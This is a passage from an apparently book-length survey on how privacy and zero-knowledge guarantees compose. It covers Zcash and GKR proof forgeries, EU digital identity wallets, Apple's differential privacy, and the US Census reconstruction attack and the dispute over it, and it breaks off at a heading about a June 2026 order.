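Cryptographers rarely face this choice, because a slightly longer key makes the adversary's advantage negligible and adds almost no work for honest users. A publisher of statistics loses accuracy with each reduction in ε. All four rows satisfy the definition, so someone deciding whether to hand over a medical record needs to know the value of ε as well as whether the system is differentially private.

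## Combining guarantees: composition and post-processing

The ε in a privacy guarantee describes one release, but a patient's record usually goes into more than one. Hospitals, insurers and registries all publish statistics, and an adversary can collect them all. The same problem arises with cryptographic protocols, which run alongside other protocols and other copies of themselves. *Composition* concerns how much of a guarantee remains when people use several guaranteed systems together, and for some definitions very little does.

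### Two hospitals and one patient

Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagined two hospitals in the same city. One publishes a 4-anonymous table of its patients and the other a 6-anonymous table. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and recently went to both hospitals, so he can find the group she belongs to in each table.

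| Hospital | Rows that could be Alice's | Diagnoses in those rows |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (twice) |
| Second | 6 | AIDS, influenza, tuberculosis (twice), cancer (twice) |

Only AIDS appears in both lists, so he learns her diagnosis. Both hospitals followed the rule, and neither could have noticed the problem without seeing the other's table.

Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of census records, with occupation as the secret. They drew two samples from each set, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately. With k = 5, an attacker who held both releases could work out the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the shared people in one set and about 60 per cent in the other. The attacker could narrow the occupation down to four possibilities for more than 60 per cent of the shared people in the first set and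 about 95 per cent in the second. These results assume that the attacker can always find each person's group. For one anonymisation method, a simple way of guessing the group was right about 70 per cent of the time.

l-diversity and t-closeness reduced the damage but did not prevent it, because two varied lists of diagnoses may still have only one in common. They also cost a great deal of detail. In the larger census set, with k = 10, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity, close to 450 when Ganta and colleagues added l-diversity, and close to 1,300 with t-closeness instead. They did not call this a flaw in the rules, whose designers had never meant them for independent releases. But a publisher usually cannot know what others will release about the same people.

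### Zero-knowledge proofs side by side

The definition of zero-knowledge requires a simulator for every verifier, but that does not guarantee that the property holds under composition. *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1990) proved that a protocol can satisfy the 1985 definition but fail to be zero-knowledge when run twice in a row.

Their counterexample uses a set of strings that work like passwords. No efficient algorithm can find a password unaided or tell a randomly chosen password from any other random string. The verifier sends the prover a string. If it is a password, the prover reveals a fact that the verifier could not have computed. If not, the prover sends back a random password. A single run is zero-knowledge, because the verifier has no password to send, and a simulator can replace the one it receives with a random string. In a second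 run, the verifier can send the password it received in the first and learn the fact.

The 1989 definition, which lets the verifier start with information such as a password, rejects this protocol and makes it safe to run proofs one after another. Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that it does not make it safe to run them at the same time. This example has a separate set of passwords for each of a huge number of indices, and two protocols:

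1. In one, the prover sends a random index i and the verifier replies with a string. If the string is a password for i, the prover reveals the fact.
2. In the other, the verifier sends an index j of its choice and the prover replies with a password for j.

Each protocol is zero-knowledge by itself, even against a verifier that brings its own information, because any list of passwords it could bring would cover only a tiny share of the indices. When both run together, the verifier waits for i, asks for a password for i in the second protocol, and uses that password in the first. The prover then reveals the fact, even though it has followed both protocols.

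These protocols are contrived, and their prover needs unlimited computing power, but ordinary protocols have a related problem. In the protocol for proving that a number is a square, running all the rounds at once would require only three messages. But the simulator would then have to guess all the challenges together, which for twenty rounds takes about a million tries instead of forty, and the number doubles with each further round. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that no simulator that works for every verifier and uses the verifier only as a black box can avoid this problem, unless an efficient algorithm could check the claim without any proof. Their result rules out the usual way of proving that the parallel version leaks nothing, but it does not show that the parallel version leaks anything. Some zero-knowledge proofs take a small, fixed number of messages, but the verifier has to keep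 some of its random choices secret, for instance by committing to its challenges in advance.

### Comparing a protocol with a trusted party

A designer cannot check a protocol against every other protocol that might run alongside it, so *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) included everything outside the protocol in its definition of security.

For each task, the designer describes an *ideal functionality*, an imaginary trusted party that does the job perfectly. In a sealed-bid auction, Alice tells the trusted party her bid, and it announces only that she has bid until she asks it to reveal the amount. An ordinary commitment can hide her bid and stop her from changing it, but still fall short of this ideal. A rival could submit a copy of Alice's commitment as his own bid, wait for her to open it, and copy the opening too. He would then tie with her without having known her bid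 in advance. The trusted party prevents this because it gives him no commitment to copy.

The definition also has an *environment*, an algorithm that represents everything else happening around the protocol. It chooses the parties' inputs, sees their outputs and can exchange messages with the adversary at any time. A protocol is *universally composable* if, for every adversary that attacks it, there is a simulator that attacks the ideal functionality such that no environment can distinguish the two attacks.

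A designer can then plan a large system as if the trusted party existed, prove that system secure, and replace the trusted party with the real protocol. If the replacement changed anything noticeable, the rest of the system would be an environment that could tell the protocol from the trusted party, which the definition rules out. This argument works no matter how many protocols are running.

Under universal composability, the simulator can no longer rewind, because the environment is in the middle of a live conversation. Without rewinding, it has no advantage over an ordinary participant, so if it could produce a convincing proof without knowing the secret, a cheating prover could run the simulator and do the same. The simulator therefore needs some other advantage, and the usual one is a *common reference string*, a random string that all the parties receive from a trusted source. The simulator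 generates this string itself and can hide a trapdoor in it. Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002), in *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, used such a string to build protocols that let several parties compute on their joint secrets. In real use, whoever generates the string could hide the same trapdoor in it, so users have to trust that nobody did. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, avoided trusted set-up by changing the definition to give the environment and the adversary some computing power beyond polynomial time.

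### Working on a published answer

Differential privacy guarantees can be combined without a trusted set-up, and the theorems have short proofs. The simplest theorem is that *post-processing*, meaning any further computation on an output that does not use the secret data again, cannot weaken the guarantee.

Applying a function F to the output of an ε-differentially private procedure K gives a result that is also ε-differentially private. For any set T of final results, let S be the set of outputs of K that F maps into T. The final result is in T exactly when K's output is in S, and the definition already limits how much one record can change the probability of S. If F is randomized, the same argument holds for each outcome of its coin tosses, so the limit also holds on average.

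A statistics office can therefore round a noisy count, or replace a count of −2 with 0, without weakening the privacy guarantee. Matching the output against a voter list is also post-processing, so the guarantee holds whatever other lists exist now or later. k-anonymity lacks this property, because anyone who knows three of the four patients in a group can delete their rows, leaving only the fourth patient's. The theorem does not apply if the processing uses the secret data again, as when an office draws ten noisy charts and publishes the one closest to the true figures.

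### Groups of people

*Group privacy* is the limit of e^(cε) that protects c people together, which comes from changing their records one at a time.

In the approximate version, the small failure probability δ grows faster, because each later step multiplies the accumulated δ by e^ε. The total for c people is δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((c−1)ε)). With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the total is about 0.002 for a household of ten. At 23 people it exceeds 1, so there is no longer any guarantee. When δ = 0, groups of any size have some guarantee.

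### Adding up the losses

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer who sees the number of employees being treated for cancer go up on the day someone new starts. The same kind of subtraction exposed the man from Cambridge. Adding noise to each day's count also makes the difference between two days noisy, and the *basic composition* theorem bounds the remaining risk.

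If two analyses use independent noise, the probability of a particular pair of answers is the product of the two separate probabilities. Changing one record multiplies each of these by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(2ε). For k analyses the limit is e^(kε), so the ε's add up. The same limit holds even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, because the limit on the second factor holds for every question. Any δ's add up too.

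If Alice's two hospitals had each published noisy counts with ε = 0.5, no pair of releases would have been more than e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely with her records as without them. Neither hospital would have needed to know about the other. In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan extended the theorem to a lifetime of such releases in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, using a game modelled on one for encryption. In each round, the adversary picks a procedure and two neighbouring databases, which may be quite different from those in earlier rounds. One database might hold Bob's real data and the other junk in its place. The adversary sees the output for the first database in every round or for the second in every round, and tries to tell which. The total ε is still at most the sum of the ε's for each round.

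Encryption rarely needs such accounting, because a negligible advantage multiplied by any polynomial number of messages is still negligible. A useful ε is never negligible, so the publisher has to track the total privacy loss across releases.

### Losses that cancel

After 100 analyses with ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a total ε of 10. Steinke shows that no better limit is possible under the original definition, because an output that reaches it can always occur. But such outputs are extremely rare. Suppose the publisher adds Laplace noise to 100 counts, and Bob's record raises each count by 1. The worst case then requires the noise to be positive in all 100 counts, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

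The *privacy loss* of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two datasets. It is positive if the output is more probable under the true dataset and negative if it is more probable under the other. The losses of separate analyses add up. Suppose Bob answers 100 questions by a form of randomized response with ε = 0.1, which makes each answer true with probability 0.525. A true answer has a loss of 0.1 and a false one a loss of −0.1. The total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. It reaches 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸.

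The *advanced composition* theorem of Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turns this cancellation into a guarantee for every kind of procedure. If each of k analyses satisfies ε-differential privacy, then for any δ′ above zero, all of them together satisfy (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy with

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The second term bounds the average total loss over k analyses. Each loss is between −ε and ε, and Dwork and colleagues proved that its average is at most ε(e^ε − 1), about 0.01 when ε is 0.1. The first term allows for a total above the average. The total behaves like a random walk with steps of at most about ε, so after k steps it typically strays from its average by about ε√k. A standard inequality shows that the total exceeds its average by more than √(2 ln(1/δ′)) times that amount with probability at most δ′. For 100 analyses with ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, the first term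 is 4.80 and the second is 1.05, so ε′ is about 5.9.

| Analyses, each with ε = 0.1 | Basic total | Advanced total, with δ′ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

For fewer than 29 analyses, the basic theorem gives the lower total ε, but for large numbers the advanced theorem gives a much lower one. To keep the total at 1 across 10,000 counts, a publisher can use an ε of only 0.0001 for each count under the basic theorem but about 0.002 under the advanced one, so the advanced theorem requires a twentieth of the noise. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact limit, which is about 4.3 for the 100 analyses.

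Even the exact theorem can waste accuracy, because it uses only each analysis's ε and δ. *Concentrated* and *Rényi* differential privacy keep more information about how the loss varies. They limit an average of powers of the probability ratio, and higher powers give more weight to rare bad outputs. These limits also add up across analyses, and the publisher converts the sum into an ε and a δ once, at the end. This helps most with normally distributed noise. Suppose a publisher adds such noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each of 100 counts. Under one concentrated version, each count contributes 1/(2 × 10²), or 0.005, for a total of 0.5. This converts to an ε of about 5.3 with a δ of 0.00001. If the publisher instead converted each count to an ε and a δ first and then applied the advanced theorem, the same noise would give an ε of about 50.

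No accounting method can stop the total privacy loss from growing as a publisher answers more questions accurately. Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack works on any publisher that answers enough questions accurately enough, so a definition that allowed unlimited accurate answers for a fixed total privacy loss would not protect the data.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Composition can also fail for properties other than secrecy. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied algorithms that classify people, mainly using a definition of fairness that requires treating similar people similarly. They showed that algorithms that are each fair on their own can be unfair when combined.

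Suppose a website shows each visitor one advertisement, chosen by auction. An employer bids the same amount for everyone who is qualified for a job. A shop that sells baby clothes bids more, but only for new parents. Each advertiser gives the same treatment to people who are alike for its purposes. Yet qualified new parents never see the job advertisement, while equally qualified people without babies do.

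Definitions that compare groups can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a firm hires people who pass two tests, and each test passes half of the men and half of the women. If the same men pass both tests but no woman passes both, the firm hires half of the men and none of the women. Checking each test separately would not reveal this disparity. Similarly, a safety property verified separately for each AI model in a larger system could fail for the system as a whole.

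Conversely, Dwork and Ilvento found that parts that seem unfair can be fair when carefully combined. For example, if one rule always picks the first of two equally good candidates and another always picks the second, tossing a coin to choose between the rules gives each candidate an equal chance.

### What a running total is good for

A definition that composes lets engineers build large systems from small parts and prove guarantees for each part separately. In a later survey of the field, Dwork called the ability to track cumulative privacy loss the key to differential privacy's success. Steinke compares the total privacy loss a publisher will allow to a financial budget. An agency with a total ε of 1 might use 0.6 on its main population table and leave 0.4 for everything else, which makes the other figures less accurate. The theorems can be used to calculate the privacy loss from each choice,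 but someone still has to decide which statistics deserve the accuracy.

Researchers also use these properties to screen new definitions. *Summarizing table*, part of a survey of differential privacy variants, records whether each variant is preserved under post-processing and composes. It also covers *convexity*, which means that if two procedures meet the definition, so does choosing between them at random.

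A bad definition can pass all of these tests. One example is the rule that changing one record may change the probability of any set of outputs by at most 0.001. This rule survives post-processing, by the same proof as before. It is also convex, and it composes, with a limit of 0.01 after ten releases. But it lets a publisher print one record in full, chosen at random from 1,000. Ten such releases stay within the 0.01 limit, yet about ten people lose their privacy completely.

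## Zero-knowledge proofs in use, 2014–2026

The three-colour protocol can prove any NP claim in zero knowledge, but it is far too slow for everyday use. A claim that translates into a graph with a million lines needs a trillion rounds. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that a prover could convince a verifier with less communication than it would take to send an ordinary proof. Silvio Micali then used Fiat and Shamir's hashing method to remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. Proofs of this kind became fast enough for real products only around 2013.

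### How the proofs became short

The prover starts by turning the claim into an *arithmetic circuit*, a list of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. To show that someone is at least 18, for example, the circuit can subtract 18 from the person's age and require seven numbers that satisfy

b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 64b₆ = age − 18.

A proof that someone is at least 18 can express the age minus 18 as a seven-bit number, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each bit b must satisfy b × (b − 1) = 0, which forces it to be 0 or 1. For a 25-year-old the difference is 7, which is 1 + 2 + 4. For a 17-year-old it is −1, which modulo the prime is a number far too large for seven bits. A real age check must also confirm that a government signed the age, which takes many thousands more steps.

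Checking every step would take the verifier as long as the computation and would expose the prover's numbers. The prover therefore encodes the numbers in polynomials so that an equation between them holds exactly when every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so for a million steps and arithmetic modulo a 255-bit prime, a false equation passes a check at one random point with probability about 2⁻²³⁵.

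The prover must fix the polynomials before learning the point. She does this with a *polynomial commitment*, a short string that binds her to a polynomial and lets her later prove its value at a point. Some systems need a *trusted set-up*, in which someone picks a secret point s, publishes disguised versions of 1, s, s² and so on, and destroys s. The prover can then work with polynomials' values at s without knowing s. Anyone who kept s could prove false claims, so groups usually generate it jointly. It stays secret as long as one member destroys her share. Ethereum, a public ledger that runs programs as well as payments, collected more than 140,000 contributions for such a set-up in 2023.

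A *transparent* set-up has no secret to destroy. Some transparent systems use ordinary hash functions for their commitments, but their proofs typically take tens or hundreds of kilobytes. Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, needs a trusted set-up for each circuit, but its proofs are much smaller. On the elliptic curve that Zcash adopted, a proof takes 192 bytes whatever the circuit's size, and a computer can check it in a few milliseconds. Like Brassard's arguments, these short proofs are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

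### Hidden payments and compressed ledgers

The digital currency Zcash, launched in October 2016, grew out of a 2014 design called Zerocash. Bitcoin publishes the amount of every payment and the addresses involved. In a private Zcash payment, the ledger holds only commitments to coins. To spend one, its owner publishes a serial number that only she can compute, and proves that it belongs to some coin on the ledger and that the payment creates no new money. The network rejects any serial number that has already been published, but neither the number nor the proof reveals which coin was spent.

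In 2018 Zcash switched to Groth16 and a redesigned circuit, which together cut the memory needed to make a payment from over 3 gigabytes to about 40 megabytes. Its newest private pool, opened in 2022, has a transparent set-up and proofs of at least about 5 kilobytes. Privacy is optional, and in late 2025 the private pools held more than a quarter of all coins.

Other systems use short proofs to save space. A *rollup* processes thousands of transactions outside Ethereum's main ledger and posts one proof that they were all valid. StarkEx and zkSync began doing this in 2020, and by 2025 rollups of this kind held a few billion dollars. Ethereum measures fees in gas. It charges 181,000 gas for the main step in checking a Groth16 proof and 21,000 for a simple payment, so checking a batch costs about as much as nine payments, however many transactions the batch contains. The rollup also pays to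 publish some data. Most rollups need their proofs to be short and sound but hide nothing from the public, despite the "ZK" in many of their names.

### Forged proofs

The best-known failures in these systems were soundness failures, which would have let someone prove a false claim. The most serious was in Zcash's original proof system, which its designers had adapted from an earlier one without writing a separate security proof. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, noticed that the published set-up contained extra values that honest provers did not need. A cheater could have used them to bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one claim into an accepted proof of another, allowing them to create coins from nothing.

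The company told almost nobody, removed the file containing the values from its website, and replaced the proof system in the October 2018 upgrade. It disclosed the flaw in February 2019. It had found no sign of counterfeiting, but counterfeiting is hard to rule out when amounts are hidden. The fraud would have been exposed if more coins had left the old private pool than had entered it.

A more common mistake was to leave part of the claim out of the hash in the Fiat–Shamir method, which is safe only if the hash covers the whole claim. Suppose the verifier checks that A + cX = B, where X is part of the claim and c is the hash. If the hash leaves out X, a forger can fix A = 3 and B = 13, compute the hash, find that c is 5, and then choose X = 2 to satisfy the equation. In 2023 Quang Dao and colleagues reported weaknesses of this kind in 36 open-source implementations of 12 proof systems.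 One of these weaknesses could have let an attacker create unlimited currency on a platform for private contracts.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system whose programmers had made no such mistake. The system uses a protocol called GKR, which checks a computation layer by layer, starting from the output. If the output is two numbers, a and b, the verifier picks a random r and checks only the combination a(1 − r) + br. In the non-interactive version, r comes from a hash, which a circuit can compute. A rigged circuit can therefore compute r in advance and output r and r − 1. If r is 5, the outputs are 5 and 4, and the combination is 5 × (−4) + 4 × 5 = 0. Two zero outputs would give the same result, so the forger can prove that both outputs were zero.

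Khovratovich and his colleagues showed that a forger could rewrite any program so that it computes the same function but lets the forger get a proof accepted for any output they choose. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi used a similar trick in 1998, but their schemes were contrived, whereas GKR is in practical use. The attack works only if the forger designed the circuit. An age check normally uses one published circuit, so a user could not supply a rigged one, though whoever wrote the circuit might.

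All of these attacks plainly violate soundness, so nobody had to revise the definition.

| Failure | Kind | Effect on the security proof | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash, disclosed 2019 | Wrong proof | There was none for the altered scheme | Counterfeiting was possible for two years |
| Weak Fiat–Shamir | Wrong implementation | Still correct, but it assumes a hash of the whole claim | Forgeries were possible until programmers corrected the hash |
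| GKR, 2025 | Wrong model | Still correct for a random oracle, but not for any real hash function | Systems that accept circuits from strangers need a redesign, such as a hash too complex for the circuits to compute |

### Wallets that prove and wallets that disclose

An identity wallet is a phone app that holds official documents in digital form. Under European Union law, every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, and certain private companies must accept these wallets a year later, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). The law requires *selective disclosure*, which lets users show some attributes and withhold the rest, but it does not require zero-knowledge proofs.

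In a common form of selective disclosure, the issuer combines each attribute with a random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. A user who wants to prove her age to a shop reveals that attribute and its random number, and the other hashes reveal nothing about her other attributes. But the shop also receives the list and the signature, which are the same every time she uses the document, so two shops that compare records can see that they served the same customer. With a zero-knowledge proof, she shows only that she holds some validly signed document saying she is over 18.

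Google uses zero-knowledge proofs in its wallet. CryptoSlate's *Google embraces zero-knowledge proof tech for enhanced privacy in digital IDs* reported the feature as active, and *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* (Stapelberg, 2025) announced in July that Google had published the code. The library, Longfellow, works with the signatures that issuers already use. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which follows a method from 1988 in which the prover runs an interactive proof by herself, commits to the transcript, and proves in zero knowledge that the transcript would have convinced a verifier. The set-up is transparent, and the only hardness assumption is about the hash function SHA-256. On a recent Mac, proving possession of one signature took 16.7 milliseconds and checking the proof took 10.3. *Our latest Linux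 Foundation Europe donation* (shelat, 2026) announced that Google was handing the library to an independent foundation.

Denmark launched its wallet, AltID, on 3 June 2026, and B.T.'s *230.000 har hentet ny mobilapp til digital legitimation* (2026) reported more than 230,000 downloads by 23 July. Biometric Update's *Denmark launches AltID digital wallet for proof of age, identity* described its age check as a zero-knowledge proof, but Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the government agency that runs the app, said it did not support zero-knowledge proofs at launch. AltID instead holds 30 signed age certificates with the same contents but different identifying data, uses each once, and then fetches more. The agency plans to add zero-knowledge proofs once the European Commission settles on a method.

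| Wallet or app | What it sends in an age check | Zero-knowledge proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Wallet | A proof made with Longfellow | Yes |
| AltID (Denmark) | A single-use signed certificate | Not at launch |
| The Commission's model age-check app | A proof, or a signed certificate as a fallback | In the specification; in use only in a demonstration build as of August 2026 |
| Germany's wallet, due on 2 January 2027 | Selected attributes with the issuer's signature | Not in the design that critics examined |
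| hashID (a private Spanish app) | A proof, according to the company | Yes, by its own account |

The European Commission's model app is a template for national age checks, separate from the wallets. Its specification at first only recommended zero-knowledge proofs, and EDRi criticized this in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*. In August 2026 the Commission made the proofs the required method, with the ordinary signed certificate as a fallback.

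Few countries will have a complete wallet by the deadline. In El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (23 October 2026), the industry expert Geert Peters counted three states as ready (Italy, Greece and Denmark), six with test versions, 17 still working on theirs, and Bulgaria as certain to miss the date. Denmark may not belong in the first group, because its agency says AltID is not meant to meet the EU law in full. In November, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported that the Commission's register listed no national wallet as certified. Germany plans a limited version for January, and Sweden expects no wallet before 2028.

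### Can anyone link two uses of a wallet?

For *Europe's Digital Wallets May Be More Traceable Than Intended*, Desmarais interviewed cryptographers who disagree about whether the wallets should launch without zero-knowledge proofs. Under EU law, nobody should be able to track users through the documents they present. Whether single-use certificates achieve this depends on the adversary. If two shops compare records, they find different signatures and learn nothing from them. But if the issuer kept a list of who received each certificate, the issuer and a shop can combine their records to identify every customer. Anna Lysyanskaya, one of 16 cryptographers who advised the Commission in 2024, objects to this second possibility. The EU's own technical framework, in a passage that Frigo and colleagues quote, calls zero-knowledge proofs "the only viable mitigation" for tracking by issuers.

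The Commission replied in June 2026 that there was no "clear, certifiable approach agreed at EU level", though member states may adopt the proofs on their own. Phone hardware was also an obstacle. Older designs for anonymous credentials use a signature scheme called BBS, and the secure chips in phones cannot perform its proofs, according to Partisia's *A cryptographer's feedback on the European Digital Identity Framework*. Without the chip, a user could copy a credential and lend it to friends. Longfellow avoids this problem because the chip only makes an ordinary signature and the phone's main processor makes the proof.

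Johannes Schönrich, of the FIM research centre in Germany, would launch now and learn from experience, but wants a binding date for adding the proofs. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, of Radboud University, wants the law to require them. He expects that services will not pay to change systems later, and that a service could refuse the new method to force users back to the old one. Lysyanskaya adds that some users may never update their wallets unless they have to. Hoepman's concern about forcing users back applies to the Commission's specification, which still includes a fallback. If a service can trigger it at will, the user's privacy depends on the service's choice. A fallback to single-use certificates would still prevent two shops from linking a user's visits, but would not hide the link from the issuer.

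### The demand for proof

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, an August article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, Barnett (2026) argued that age checks can do harm even when they hide the user's data. Anyone who must present a credential to use a website depends on its issuer, and a government could press the issuer to refuse or withdraw the credential. The EFF also warned that issuers could track each use, and reported that a researcher had fooled the Commission's app with a browser extension that repeatedly submitted the same "over-18" token.

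Iain Corby, who heads a trade association for age-check companies, replied that the EFF was blaming the technology for bad deployments. He argued that a well-designed system prevents the issuer from learning where a proof is used, and that auditors can check this. He is right about tracking, which zero-knowledge proofs can prevent. But his answer does not deal with people being refused access, because even the most private proof is useless to someone who cannot get a credential. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi of the browser company Brave, raises the same concern about excluding people and creating new points of control.

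Soundness guarantees only that a valid credential exists on the other end of the connection, so the person using the website may not be its owner. If a site cannot link two proofs, it also cannot easily notice a whole classroom using one adult's credential. Designers could limit such sharing by giving each credential a different serial number for each site, like the ones that stop people from spending a Zcash coin twice, but the site could then recognize the same credential on every visit.

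## Differential privacy in use and in dispute, 2016–2026

Differential privacy, unlike the soundness of a proof system, is a matter of degree, and anyone who uses it has to choose a value for ε. Apple announced in 2016 that its devices would add noise to reports about what users typed, but it did not disclose its ε. Jun Tang and colleagues worked it out from the software a year later. Each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of 16 a day and reset the budget daily. The system satisfied the definition, but the definition guaranteed Apple's users very little at that level, since e¹⁶ is about nine million.

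The most contested use of differential privacy was by the US Census Bureau, which adopted it for the 2020 census after attacking its own tables from 2010.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that reveals what a particular person told it. For the 2010 census, it swapped the locations of some households and then published counts for areas as small as a census block, which can have a single resident. It considered the individual records behind those counts too risky to publish in full, even after swapping, so it released only a 10 per cent sample, with further changes, and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Withholding the records made sense only if nobody could reconstruct them from the counts.

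In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct individual records from census tables. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, which gave sex, age, race and ethnicity by block or by tract, a larger area made up of blocks. These held about 5 billion independent counts for 308.7 million people, or roughly 16 per person. One block in South Dakota had a single resident, so three tables were enough to learn that he was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. In larger blocks, each count becomes an equation, because the number of records with certain features must equal the published figure. Standard software then looks for a list of records that satisfies all the equations. No national statistics office had previously shown that Dinur and Nissim's kind of attack works on this scale.

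A list that fits the tables might still be wrong, so Abowd and colleagues had the software search for the two fitting lists that differed most. If even those two were identical, only one list fit, and it had to match the confidential file. This was true of 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can run the same check using only published data. Nationally, at most 20.1 per cent of the rebuilt records could differ from the confidential ones. Any errors had to be in race or ethnicity, because two of the tables gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups in every block. An earlier version of the analysis, which used 32 tables, found unique solutions for 82.9 million people. Adding two tables about race gave unique solutions for another 14.3 million.

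The rebuilt records have no names, so an attacker has to link them to a list that has them. The Bureau tried this with commercial files it bought around 2010, although only 37 per cent of their entries agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. It also simulated a better-informed attacker who had these details correct. The attacker copied race and ethnicity from the rebuilt record to the named person, and the Bureau checked them against the person's real answers.

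The people most at risk were those who were alone in their sex and age group in the block and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. Blocks with a unique solution contained 3.4 million such people, and the attacker's inference was right for 95 per cent of them. Guessing the block's most common race or ethnicity would have been wrong for all of them.

### How much of the matching was luck

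The Bureau's earlier figures were larger and easier to criticize. During a lawsuit in 2021 it said that 46 per cent of the rebuilt records matched real ones exactly, and that an attacker with accurate outside data could identify up to 179 million people, 58 per cent of the population.

In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, estimated how well someone would do by guessing. They filled imaginary blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed the national distribution, then generated a second random set of people and counted how many matched. They assumed that guesses of race and ethnicity would be right 78 per cent of the time, because on average 78 per cent of people belong to the majority group in their block. About 41 per cent of the guesses matched on age,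 sex, race and ethnicity, against roughly 46 per cent for the Bureau's reconstruction. They concluded that chance explained most of the Bureau's result.

Abowd and colleagues replied that this method overcounts matches because several guesses can match the same real person. If one person in 160 is a woman aged 50, a block of 300 people has about an 85 per cent chance of containing at least one. Ten guesses of "a woman aged 50" would all count as correct even if only one such woman lived there. The Bureau's method removes each real record once a guess has matched it, so nine of the ten would fail. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) makes the same objection, that the simulation measures how likely a block is to contain somebody of a given age and sex.

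Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. Searching for the two most different lists that fit a block's tables answers this objection for the 97 million people in blocks where only one list fits. Elsewhere, some doubt remains about race and ethnicity.

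Another objection is about what counts as identifying someone. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) describes a block with ten women aged 22 to 24, all non-Hispanic white. An attacker who links records by age and sex cannot tell which record belongs to which woman, and the paper estimates that close to 80 per cent of the Bureau's claimed matches were random in this way. This is a fair criticism of the 179 million, because anyone could infer those women's race from the block as a whole, so a correct inference does not show that their own records leaked. The 3.4 million are a much better measure because the inference depends on each person's own record, although they make up only about 1 per cent of the population.

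Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity as an illustration. They suggested that people would care more about whether the census had recorded a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allowed, but they did not reconstruct those attributes.

### A number for the 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau added random noise to counts for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas down to the block. It then adjusted the noisy counts until they were whole numbers, none was negative, and the block counts added up to the county counts. Because the adjustment was post-processing, it did not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it introduced more errors. Raising negative counts to zero tends to add people to nearly empty places, and larger places then have to lose people to keep the totals right. Some blocks ended up with children and no adults in the adjusted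 data.

The Bureau released trial versions for people to compare with the 2010 tables, and raised ε as complaints came in. For the tables about people, ε was 4 in the 2020 trials, 10.3 in April 2021, and 17.14 in the final redistricting data that August, with a δ of one in ten billion. The tables about housing units had a separate ε of 2.47. Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard found that the April version tended to undercount precincts with a mix of races or parties. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method, and lost.

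An ε of 17.14 allows a ratio of about 28 million, so the formal guarantee is close to empty in the worst case. The Bureau divided this total among six levels of geography and many tables, so any single block count had far more protection than the total suggests. The other evidence is experimental. Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system withstood their reconstruction attack, and that suppression or heavier swapping would either have failed to stop it or damaged the redistricting data too much. Designers judged ciphers the same way before 1982, by whether they resisted known attacks. Desfontaines, a critic of the later ban on noise, acknowledges in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that, of the options that stopped the attack, the Bureau chose the one that preserved the most useful data, and that it chose the parameters for usefulness too. He adds that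 the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010 and that their errors had become impossible to ignore.

The Bureau added no noise to the state population totals, which determine how many seats each state gets in Congress. Since the original definition rules out publishing exact figures, the 2020 guarantee compares only datasets with the same state totals. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) showed that a version of record swapping meets a guarantee of this kind too, if all the figures that swapping leaves unchanged are held fixed. Swapping leaves many more figures unchanged, so a small ε for swapping may mean less protection than a large ε for the 2020 system.

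### The order of 4 June 2026

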